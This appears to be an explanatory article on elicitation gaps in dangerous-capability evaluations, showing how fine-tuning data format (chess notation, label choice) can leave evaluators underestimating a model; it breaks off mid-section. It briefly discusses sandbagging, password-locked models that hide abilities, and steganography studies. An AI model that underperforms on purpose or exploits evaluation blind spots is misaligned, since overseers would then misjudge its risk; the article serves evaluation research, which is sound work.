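# Capability Elicitation Gaps from Changes in Fine-Tuning Data Format

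## How evaluators infer what a model can do

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or other means. Safety evaluators use it to learn, before a developer releases a model, how much the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the purpose is to avoid underestimating what models can do. One of the stronger methods is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a comparatively small dataset. The evaluator trains the model on the dangerous task, or on a harmless substitute, and treats the resulting score as close to the highest anyone could get.

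Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. She fine-tunes it on 2,000 protocols with one faulty step each, and it then finds the faulty step in 40% of protocols outside the training set. This is below the 60% threshold for concern, so the developer releases the model. A few months later, a small biotechnology firm rewrites the same 2,000 protocols in a different layout, without adding information, and fine-tunes the same model on them for about the same cost. The firm's version scores 65%. The evaluator measured her fine-tuned model correctly, but her result underestimated how well the original model could perform after fine-tuning.

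Theodore Chapman raised this possibility in 2024 after fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, to play chess. The model made illegal moves more often when each training game was formatted as a series of chat messages than when it was formatted as one block of text.

### What fine-tuning works on

A developer first pre-trains a language model on a huge corpus of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Chat models still continue a sequence of tokens, which *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, treats as the critical point for understanding them.

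A conversation has to become a single sequence before the model can process it. The chat template does this by wrapping each message in markers and a role label: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. The model then continues from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Small formatting errors can matter. Sebastian Raschka points out in *Why prompt templates matter* that a newline before the assistant's response, or a space inside a marker, changes how the text splits into tokens, and that a duplicated opening marker can change a model's behaviour even though the prompt looks almost the same to a person.

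In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the answer, training lowers the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no example answers. A reward function scores each attempt, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

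Both methods can update all the model's weights, or they can use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which is much cheaper. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W (up to a scaling constant). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is a file of some tens of megabytes, as the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains, and a user can swap one adapter for another without reloading the base model. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at small ranks, though it did worse when attached only to the model's attention layers. Price matters here because it determines how many people can afford to try a run.

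### One example in two formats

Whichever method she uses, the trainer has to choose a data format. This is how a training example presents its information (notation, message structure, labels, layout of the solution), as distinct from the information itself.

One protocol from the case above is a version of the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. The technician heats the sample to separate the strands, cools it so that short primers can attach, then warms it so that an enzyme can build the copy. In the faulty version, the sample stays at 95 °C during the second step, which is too hot for the primers to attach.

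| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| The steps | "Denature at 95 °C for 30 s. Anneal at 95 °C for 30 s. Extend at 72 °C for 60 s." | "1 den T95 t30", "2 ann T95 t30", "3 ext T72 t60" |
| Message structure | The whole protocol in one user message | One user message for each step |
| Answer in the training example | "Annealing" | "2" |

A molecular biologist would find the mistake in either version, since both contain the same error and the same steps, temperatures and times. The second might be more annoying to read.

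In training, though, these are two different prediction problems. Write z for the information in an example and φ for the format that turns z into a prompt and an answer. SFT lowers the loss on φ(z) and never operates on z itself. The starting model probably saw a lot of text resembling format A in pre-training and little resembling format B. It is not obvious in advance whether the two runs will end at the same level of skill.

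### The five-step inference

Chapman describes the reasoning behind a typical fine-tuning evaluation roughly like this:

1. Choose a reasonable prompt format.
2. Build a dataset of high-quality examples and write them in that format.
3. Fine-tune the model on the dataset and measure its performance.
4. Assume that models fine-tuned with other formats would do about as well.
5. Conclude that probably nobody else can get much better performance on the same task from the same model while spending much less money.

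The dispute is about step 4. Evaluators carry out the earlier steps and can document them, but step 4 is an assumption, usually unstated. Without it, the conclusion does not follow from the measurement.

Chapman rejects the assumption that every competent fine-tuning run will reach about the same score, but there is a plausible argument for it. Pre-training is vastly larger than fine-tuning, so, on this view, if a model can do a task at all, the machinery for doing it is already in the weights, and fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to it. That takes little training, while improving the machinery takes a lot. Any competent run should therefore make the connection quickly and then stall, and because every sensible format leads to the same machinery, the scores should be about the same. If this is right, an evaluator needs to test only one format. If it is wrong even occasionally, an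 evaluator who measures 40% has little assurance that someone else won't get 65% with a different format.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune, is a large real-world case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous the model could become if misused. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a web browser, on data that included protocols to which another of its models, o3, had added deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking puzzles. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols, and it scored below o3 across OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI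 had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that there are many possible technical approaches. They concentrated on RL, but also briefly tried SFT and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act), and report that these had minimal effect in cybersecurity. Concentrating on one approach is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it involves a wider version of step 4, since any claim about the worst case has to assume that untried approaches would not have done much better.

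### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measured and the best that another party could get from the same model at a stated cost:

G(C) = S\*(C) − S_measured,

where S\*(C) is the best score reachable at cost C. Leaving C out would make the definition useless, because somebody with unlimited money could train what amounts to a new model on top of the old one, and every gap would be enormous. In the protocol example the gap is at least 25 points at the biotechnology firm's budget. For a hobbyist with a hundred dollars it might be 3 points, or it might be negative, in which case the evaluator's score really does bound what the hobbyist can do. Nobody observes S\*(C) directly. When an outsider gets a better result, that only puts a floor under the gap.

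An evaluator also has to say which class of actors she has in mind, because outsiders are limited by more than money. Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method, had asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about compute, expertise and data. METR also notes that the threat model leaves out cases such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to build on. Anyone who used those weights would pay almost nothing for the start-up's work, so C is harder to determine than it seems.

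The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), also ties elicitation to a class of actors. Companies that sign it commit to at least matching the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario, and it lists fine-tuning among the techniques. The Code's security provisions specify one such class as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to a million euros. For elicitation, the relevant actors depend on the scenarios each company draws up.

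OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, says that evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could extract, including through fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving. It repeats this point in its later *Frontier Governance Framework* and adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had.

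This seems right, but a release decision needs an upper bound, and the only way to get one from the lower bound is to estimate G. Step 4 of the inference effectively assumes that format contributes about zero to G.

Other writers use the term in much the same way. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how those capabilities were elicited. Such accounts are often missing. In their audit of academic evaluations, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They also coin the phrase "publication elicitation gap" for a different idea, the gap between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader would take it to be about.

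A gap in elicitation is different from a gap in knowledge. If a model lacks the facts that a task requires, rearranging the same examples will not supply them, and a party who raises the score by adding new material has taught the model something. OpenAI tried to produce a gap in knowledge when it built gpt-oss, by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. (It had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without the same cut.)

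Evaluators can in principle tell the two gaps apart by fine-tuning again on the same budget, with the same information in the training set but a different format. If the score reliably improves, the improvement comes from the format. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a layout that includes the intermediate steps of a solution adds information that a bare answer lacks. A real adversary also has no reason to make only one kind of change, and the biotechnology firm could change the layout and add new protocols at the same time.

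### Bounding people and bounding models

Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or interacting with the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on how dangerously the model might perform because inputs during deployment bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

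Evaluators use overlapping techniques to bound what malicious users might do with a model and how badly the model itself might behave. In both cases, they test a substitute that they control. To imitate malicious users, they employ a group of testers called a red team. To imitate the model at its worst, they build a version that behaves as badly as the original plausibly might, for example if the original had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming during the evaluation). A developer may well do both for the same release.

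Chapman treats data format as a problem for human-bounding elicitation. In the protocol example, an outsider found a layout that the evaluator had not tried, and the model did better with it. This could happen without the model concealing an ability. According to Clymer, whether a red team's result holds as a bound depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with those of the people it stands in for. Those people are much harder to match when they include everyone who can download the weights.

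## The chess experiment that raised the problem

Chess is a convenient task for testing step 4, the assumption that other formats would do about as well, because the same game can be written down in several ways and a program can check every answer. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) to play chess in two formats, with several wordings of each, and compared the results. Evan Hubinger supervised the work at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for safety researchers.

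### Two ways to write the same game

Chess players usually record games in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which gives each move as a piece and a destination square. "Bc4" means that a bishop moves to the square c4. Pawns have no letter, so "e4" is a pawn move. The table shows one opening in each format, with Black to move.

| | Block format | Move-by-move format |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Act as a chess tutor and suggest the next move | Play a game of chess against the user |
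| User messages | One: "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4" | Three: "e4", "Qh5", "Bc4" |
| Earlier assistant messages | None | Two: "e5", "Nc6" |
| What the model has to supply | Black's third move | Black's third move |

Both formats contain the same moves in the same order. Chapman points out that a person who can read the block format has almost nothing to learn before reading the other, except to skip a couple of lines after each move.

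Chapman also varied the wording within each format. Some block prompts asked for play at a 2000 Elo level (a strong club player on the usual chess rating scale). Others gave sample moves, told the model which colour it was playing, or repeated the task at the end of the user's message. The move-by-move format came in five versions. One numbered White's moves, one spelled moves out in words ("pawn to e4"), one repeated the task at the end, and one replaced the system message with tutor instructions much like those in the block prompts. The plain versions of the two formats differ in more than one way, and these variations help separate the effects of those differences. If the block format did better because of its tutor instructions or move numbers, adding them to the move-by-move format should have helped it too.

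### Scoring the moves

The test positions came from about 6,000 human games on the website Lichess with at least 30 minutes per player, about 500 games that the chess engine Stockfish 16 played against itself at five strength settings, and about 300 games by GPT-3.5 or a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Chapman picked a random point in each game, gave the model the moves so far and sampled its next move at temperature 1, which means the model drew a move according to its own probabilities instead of always choosing the likeliest one. Every position came from the third turn or later because the model was much less likely to answer in the wrong format once the prompt contained a few moves.

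The main measure was the rate of illegal moves. In the position above, Rh6 would be illegal, because Black's rook would have to pass through its own pawn. Chapman separately counted as invalid any answer that could never be a chess move, such as commentary or gibberish.

The other measure was regret, which is how much worse the position becomes if the model moves than if Stockfish does:

regret = V(after Stockfish's move) − V(after the model's move),

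where V is Stockfish's own evaluation from the mover's side. In the position above, 3...g6 attacks White's queen, blocks its path to f7 and costs Black little. The move 3...Nf6 is just as legal, but White replies 4. Qxf7 and it is checkmate, so the regret is enormous.

Regret worked less well here, although it sounds like the better measure of chess skill. It varied a lot from position to position, so the averages were uncertain. It is also defined only for legal moves, so to keep the comparison fair, Chapman used only positions in which every model being compared had made a legal move. This excluded many of the positions the models found hardest, and in many of those that remained, every model played a nearly perfect move.

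Small differences in the illegal-move rate also matter more than they might seem to. Suppose that errors were independent. A model with a 5% rate would then get through 40 of its own moves without an illegal one about 13% of the time. At 25%, it would manage this about once in 100,000 games, and at 0.25%, in about 90% of games. (Real errors tend to pile up late in a game, so these figures are only rough.)

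### Before fine-tuning

The worst prompt led to illegal moves slightly more than 25% of the time and the best roughly 5%, excluding prompts that often produced answers that weren't moves at all. Some of the differences were hard to predict. Dropping the request for 2000 Elo play changed little, as did telling the model it was playing White, which was false for half the positions. But adding the sentence "Output your move in algebraic notation without commentary" helped dramatically.

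Adding three sample moves made performance much worse. One of the samples, "aRxd3#", isn't correct SAN, which puts the distinguishing letter after the piece ("Raxd3#"). This error might partly explain the drop, but Chapman did not test a corrected version.

The move-by-move prompts produced more illegal moves and worse legal ones. At this stage they looked like other bad prompts. An evaluator who saw these results would probably have expected all the prompts to perform equally well after fine-tuning.

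Others had already noticed that GPT-3.5 plays much better from a complete game record. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes games in which the user pasted the whole record into every message, and the model played at around 1000 Elo and made legal moves for the first 20 to 30 turns. When the user played in an ordinary conversational style, the model was unable to find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. These results come from a handful of games and involved no fine-tuning. GPT-4 was much less sensitive to the change and could play legally for a long time in conversation too.

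### After fine-tuning

Chapman used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which the model proposes N answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best one, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Chapman did this for each prompting scheme and then reran the same tests.

The differences in wording largely disappeared, but the difference in structure remained. The illegal-move rates formed two clusters. Without exception, the models trained on the block format were in the lower cluster and the models trained on the move-by-move format were in the higher one. Neither the move numbers nor the tutor instructions were enough to move a model trained on the move-by-move format into the lower cluster. Regret showed the same pattern, but less clearly.

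The wording differences disappeared after fine-tuning, which is some evidence for step 4. An evaluator could have started from any of the block prompts, even one that looked bad at first, and fine-tuning would have led to about the same result. If outsiders could change only the wording, she would have had little to worry about. But she would have run into trouble if she had chosen the move-by-move format, which is a natural way to play chess with a chat model.

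Chapman also tested whether the fine-tuned models had learned to play in the same way, by counting how often each pair of models chose the same move in the same position. If fine-tuning only connects each prompt to the same chess-playing machinery, all the fine-tuned models should agree with one another about equally often. The five models trained on the block format did agree at high and very uniform rates, but the move-by-move models did not. They agreed with the fine-tuned block models less often than the original GPT-3.5 did when given a block prompt. By this measure, changing only the prompt brought GPT-3.5 closer to the better behaviour than fine-tuning it on the move-by-move format did.

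The agreement figures need some care, because the models were sampling. If two models give move m the probabilities p(m) and q(m), they agree with probability

A = Σₘ p(m) q(m).

If a model chooses among three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two copies of it will agree 46% of the time. If the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, they will agree 82% of the time. The block models may therefore agree with each other so often partly because they have become more decisive. Still, the low agreement between the two groups is hard to explain if every format led to the same behaviour.

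### The model that nobody had to fine-tune

None of the fine-tuned chat models made legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which Chapman used without fine-tuning. This completion model, which continues text instead of replying to messages, made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

Its chess ability was already well known. Slatton (2023) estimated its strength at around 1800 Elo soon after OpenAI released it. It easily beat Stockfish at a level he put at 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4, a chat model, to play at even 1000 Elo, despite giving it descriptions of the board and letting it reason in writing. In *Playing chess with large language models*, published the week of the release, Carlini (2023) wrote that every earlier machine-learning model that was good at chess had needed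 a design made specifically for games.

The completion model's strength depended heavily on the game it was continuing. A commenter on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* found that if White marches the king out into the open, the model copies the idea with its own king, and White can checkmate it on move 9. (Under Dynomight's post on the same model, one reader offered to bet that OpenAI was secretly passing its moves to a chess engine. An engine would not have played like that.)

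Because the chat models did not catch up with the completion model, Chapman infers that either the chat format or the chat training robustly hurt performance across all the prompts. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the two data formats, since the completion model has different weights and may have seen different chess data. Its prompt also imitated the file of a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, with their ratings and a result line in which the model's side had won, while the chat prompts had no such header. The difference isn't strictly an elicitation gap, because it is between two models. Before any fine-tuning, Chapman also could not confidently distinguish the best chat prompts from the completion model by regret. The chat model's visible shortfall was mostly in following the rules reliably.

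### What the commenters disputed

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, liked the experiment but thought the title claimed too much. He asked Chapman to change it, and the post now has the title he suggested, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024). The abstract still makes the broad claim that fine-tuning with one format does not usefully bound performance with another.

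Roger's main worry was that Chapman might not have trained the models enough. Chapman did not report the number of training examples or any search over the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Roger had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and had found that fine-tuning worked far less well with too few epochs or the wrong learning rate. He expected GPT-3.5 to need many more examples in an unusual format, but said he would be surprised if it needed a huge number.

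Chapman's results can't settle this, because each model has only one score, taken after one amount of training. The move-by-move models might just have been learning more slowly, and might have caught up with ten times as many examples.

The missing learning curves leave it open whether the experiment found a lasting limit on what GPT-3.5 can learn in one format or a difference in how fast it learns. If the two formats eventually reach the same score, the choice between them doesn't matter much to an evaluator who can train until scores stop rising. But if one format needs ten times the data to reach that score, an evaluator on a fixed budget will do better with the other. An evaluator who stops early will also underestimate what the model can do.

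Best-of-N training raises another problem, which Roger called exploration. A model can learn only from moves that it proposes. If each candidate is good with probability p, then the chance of at least one good candidate is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With N = 4, this is 94% when p = 0.5 but only 76% when p = 0.3. A model that starts out worse in the move-by-move format could therefore end up with worse training examples, and the format would have changed the information in the dataset as well as its presentation. Roger asked whether the result would hold with training on "gold samples", meaning good moves from an outside source. Chapman describes the training data as constant across formats. If this means that every model trained on the same positions and winning moves, the exploration problem goes away, but the post does not explain how the candidates were generated, so it is hard to be sure.

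Roger also asked whether each setup had only a single training run. His own experiments on steganography (hiding messages in text) had varied from run to run, and he had needed several random seeds to get meaningful results. Even if each of Chapman's setups had only one run, there were several setups in each format, and every move-by-move setup did worse than every setup in the other format. Assuming five runs per format, luck alone would put all five move-by-move runs at the bottom about once in 252 times, so an unlucky seed is a poor explanation of the clusters. A poor learning rate could still explain them, because it could have hurt every move-by-move run in the same way.

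The adapter's effect is harder to determine. Roger suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very light LoRA, too weak to overcome the change of format. He wanted to know what would happen with full-weight fine-tuning, but an outside customer couldn't find out. He suggested training a new model from scratch on half chess and half ordinary web text, so that a researcher could try both methods.

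He objected to generalizing from the result because GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in exactly the notation that worked best. A different format might then make the model worse for much the same reason that GPT-4 gets worse when it has to write in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, provides some indirect support for the claim about training data by quoting an OpenAI paper on GPT-4. According to that paper, GPT-4's training data included chess games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a file format that combines SAN with a header, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-3.5 is a different model, but OpenAI could plausibly have used similar data for it.

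If Roger is right, the chess result still stands, but its implications for evaluating dangerous tasks are unclear. Chapman thinks chess is the easy case, because anyone can guess that ordinary chess notation is worth trying. For tasks such as METR's tests of whether a model can copy itself and operate autonomously, the best format isn't obvious, and a simple one that nobody has tried might work substantially better. But if pre-training contains no favoured format for a task, the model may perform about equally poorly in all of them, and switching formats would help little. An experiment on a single game with a very standard notation can't show which of these possibilities is correct.

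A second commenter agreed with Roger about the title and doubted that the result had much to do with formatting. The commenter wrote that small changes in a fine-tuning setup often have large effects on performance, and that the problem gets worse with reinforcement learning, which would make bad formatting one of many ways to get a disappointing result. This is a fair objection to Chapman's emphasis on format, but if seeds and learning rates matter as well, an outsider has more ways to beat the evaluator's score. The commenter accepted that one should be very careful about treating any particular run as an upper bound, but still found it plausible that trying very hard at fine-tuning elicits more for the effort than trying very hard at prompting.

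### Dynomight's chess tests

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play chess against Stockfish. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was surprisingly competitive, at least against Stockfish's lower settings, while the other models did poorly.

*Rauno's Shortform* lists several explanations that Dynomight first considered. One was that large base models can play chess but instruction tuning (the training that makes a model follow requests) destroys the ability. Another was that OpenAI had trained this model on more chess games. The first explanation fits the OpenAI models fairly well, but it fits other developers' models less well because Dynomight found no comparable gap between their base and chat versions.

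About a week later, Dynomight published a theory much closer to Chapman's, that a completion model naturally continues a game record with a sensible move, and that something about presenting the task as a conversation makes the moves much worse. According to Willison, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing only the prompt. The two most effective changes were giving the model three examples of inputs with the expected outputs and having it repeat all the previous moves before giving its next one.

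The repetition is especially interesting in light of Chapman's result. When GPT-4o writes out the game so far, it produces a block of ordinary notation directly in front of the move that it has to predict. It creates the better format for itself, inside its own answer. (It also gets to do more computation before committing to a move, so the format may not deserve all the credit.)

Dynomight's examples helped, while Chapman's sample moves made GPT-3.5 worse, but the two prompts were rather different. Chapman listed three isolated moves to show what an answer should look like, whereas Dynomight gave complete inputs with their answers.

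These gains came from prompting, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens after fine-tuning. They do show how easily someone could have dismissed an ability that GPT-4o already had. Dynomight also did some fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

One claim in the comments under Dynomight's first post fits poorly with Chapman's findings. A reader linked to an OpenAI employee's post about fine-tuning on chess, and someone replying took this to mean that 100 examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 in chat mode up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If so, Chapman's fine-tuned models, including the block-format ones, fell short because of something in the training examples or settings, and Roger was right to suspect the fine-tuning. But the claim is second-hand, and it doesn't include the data format or how performance was measured. "The level of" the completion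 model could mean its playing strength, and when measured by regret, Chapman's best prompts already gave results that were hard to distinguish from that model's.

### Fine-tuning on other chess notations

SAN records how a game has gone, so the reader has to work out where the pieces now stand. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) records the position itself, rank by rank. The position in the table above looks like this in FEN:

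r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR b KQkq - 3 3

In a FEN string, lower-case letters are Black's pieces, capitals are White's, and digits count empty squares. The rest gives the side to move, the castling rights and some counters. GPT-3.5 did badly with FEN, even though it should in principle make the task easier by removing the need to replay the game. A commenter on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that GPT-3.5 had trouble keeping the FEN correct from the start and made its first illegal move on move 7. Another commenter suggested that it hadn't seen many FENs in training, which would mean that familiarity with a notation mattered more than its convenience.

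Fine-tuning can teach a language model to play chess from FEN, a notation that GPT-3.5 could barely handle in a prompt. One model, trained by supervised fine-tuning to give the best move for positions in FEN, reached an Elo rating of 1788 against Stockfish when it could sample ten times, which is about the strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two ratings don't show which notation is better for fine-tuning, because the starting models and the training data were different. A cleaner experiment would train one model on FEN and another on PGN, using identical games, and compare their playing strength. A third commenter on the same post wished someone had done this.

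*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) gives some idea of how much training might be enough. Fauber fine-tuned two very small language models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems, and Fauber also examined how additional epochs improved the results. If models this small can learn the rules from fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could probably have learned them in the move-by-move format, which favours Roger's guess that the clusters would merge with enough training. But training on a million examples may well teach the model chess from scratch instead of eliciting an ability it already has.

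More recently, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train a language model either to predict the best move directly or to produce sequences of several moves, and then applied reinforcement learning. The final models played about equally well, with the best-move version strongest, but their written reasoning differed more. After training on single best moves, reinforcement learning produced reasoning that was inconsistent with the move the model chose, while training on sequences led to faithful reasoning and a more stable RL stage. The two datasets contained different information, so this isn't a pure test of format. It does show that two models can reach similar scores after learning from quite different examples. This is the assumption in step 4, but Chapman did not find the same result with GPT-3.5.

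## Why a difference in format can survive fine-tuning

Chapman's chess result is surprising only if you expect models fine-tuned on any reasonable format to reach the same score. One reason to expect this is the view Chapman attacks, that if the ability is already in the model, fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to it.

Some strong evidence for this view comes from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), in which supervised fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The proposed explanation is that the model could already reason, and the examples only taught it to format its reasoning as written steps. If so, later training could not elicit an ability that the model had not acquired in pre-training.

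The researchers behind *The Elicitation Game* compared several ways of unlocking password-locked models without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and steering the model's internal activations didn't work. (An ability that researchers have locked away with some extra training may be unusually easy to unlock with some more.)

### What pre-training changes

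Chapman replied in a second post in 2024, accepting that format makes almost no difference if the dataset is good enough to teach a randomly initialized model the whole task. For example, if a network starts with random weights and has to label positive tweets "1" and negative tweets "0", swapping the labels gives it practically the same problem, because neither token means anything to it yet.

Pre-training breaks this symmetry. In a vast amount of pre-training text, "1" stands for yes, true and good, so the swapped labels conflict with what the model has learned. Fine-tuning datasets are also far too small to teach a task from nothing. They work because the model has already learned English, what a tweet is and how to recognize a complaint, so the examples only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Some formats may indicate this much better than others, and a few hundred examples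 may not make up the difference.

Chapman's example from practice is refusal training. A person needs very few examples to understand that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make napalm, yet Chapman knew of no model that refused robustly while remaining useful. The example is suggestive, but refusal is an unusually harsh test. Attackers search for the exceptions, so even a model that had generalized correctly to 99.9% of requests would fail.

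### Four ways to label a tweet

For a more controlled test, Chapman fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, to classify the sentiment of 256 tweets, half of them positive. The prompt asked the model to evaluate a text and output only its evaluation, but did not mention sentiment. GPT-4o-mini can classify sentiment well when asked to, so a failure here would be due to poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

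Chapman trained models on the same 256 tweets with four sets of single-token labels, using three runs for each set. All the tweets were in one batch, so each pass through the data updated the weights once. Chapman then tested the models on new English tweets and on two tasks that differed from the training data. In one, the prompt and tweets were translated into French. In the other, the prompt included "a twist" telling the model to output the opposite of its evaluation, so a model trained on the first set of labels below should answer "0" to a cheerful tweet.

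| Label for a positive tweet | Label for a negative tweet | Carried over to French | Carried over to the "opposite" task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | At some checkpoints |
| Positive | Negative | Yes | At some checkpoints |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Never |
| Horizontal | Vertical | Yes | Never |

All four sets of labels led to good performance on new English tweets, and every model put nearly all its probability on the two permitted labels. The choice of labels made a difference when the instructions changed, but an evaluator who tested only on tweets like those in the training set would have had little reason to worry about it.

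It is a bit odd that the models trained on reversed digits failed the "opposite" test. A model that had lost its fine-tuning, ignored the instruction to invert the labels and gone back to using "1" for positive tweets would have passed by accident. The models had evidently retained the reversed labels but could not invert them on request.

Chapman thinks dangerous-capability evaluations usually resemble the "opposite" test more than the English one, because any training set covers a much narrower range of situations than the behaviour evaluators care about. In the earlier protocol example, the 2,000 training protocols might all contain wrong temperatures or times, while a real user might need to find a contaminated reagent.

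The experiment is still weak evidence against an actual evaluation. Few evaluators would label positive tweets "Horizontal", and Chapman acknowledges that the advantage of the sensible labels was probably predictable. The labels also carry slightly different information, because "Positive" indicates what kind of judgement the trainer wants, whereas a model trained with "Horizontal" has to work this out from the tweets. Reasoning before answering would have made the task much easier, but Chapman deliberately prevented the models from doing so.

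The sentiment experiment also doesn't reproduce the chess result. Chapman tested each chess model in its training format and still found a gap, whereas the sentiment models showed no comparable failure until the task changed. The same mechanism might explain both results, but the sentiment experiment can't establish that.

### Hyperpolation

Chapman describes the "opposite" test as a case of hyperpolation, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Ord considers someone who knows a function's value at some points and wants to estimate it elsewhere. If all the known points lie on a line, estimating a value between them is interpolation, estimating a value further along the line is extrapolation, and estimating a value off the line is hyperpolation. More generally, hyperpolation means estimating the value at a point outside the smallest flat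 space that contains all the known points.

This sounds hopeless, because the data never vary in the new direction. Ord's main example shows how it can work. Suppose that scientists measure a wavy curve and find that it fits

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², so the curve could be a slice, taken 20 units from the centre, through the surface

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)).

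This surface is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pool. It is simpler than the slice because it lacks the arbitrary constant, which gives the scientists some reason to believe in it. If the full surface were more complicated than the slice, too many surfaces would fit the measurements for them to pick out the right one. Ord also describes a lazier option that is always available: copying the curve unchanged into the new direction, so that f(x, y) = f(x). He calls this nearest-neighbour hyperpolation.

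Chapman's training set always used English and the same instruction, so it included neither French tweets nor the "opposite" instruction. But translating a tweet doesn't change its correct label, so a model can succeed in French by ignoring the language, whereas ignoring the "opposite" instruction would give the wrong answer every time. This may be why the French test didn't separate the four sets of labels, though Chapman declines to explain the detailed pattern because plausible stories are too easy to write.

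Ord also treats all these kinds of generalization as Bayesian inference, which gives a more exact version of Chapman's argument. Let h₁ be the rule that the trainer wants the model to learn, and let h₂ be a narrower rule that gives the same answers on the whole training set D. Both rules fit the data equally well, so

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂).

The training data cancel out of the ratio, so a thousand more English tweets with the same instruction wouldn't change it. The model's prior preference between the rules, which comes from pre-training, would determine which one it follows. A change of format can change that preference. Neural networks aren't exact Bayesian reasoners, but the equation shows how a difference in format could survive any amount of additional data of the same kind. It doesn't directly explain the chess gap, because more chess games in a given format help distinguish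 good play from bad play in that format.

### Searching for better training examples

Chapman's proposed remedy is to look for training examples that differ in as many ways as possible but push the model's weights in similar directions. The push from example i is its loss gradient gᵢ, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. If the trainer takes a small step of size η to lower the loss on example i, the loss on another example j changes by about

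−η gᵢ · gⱼ.

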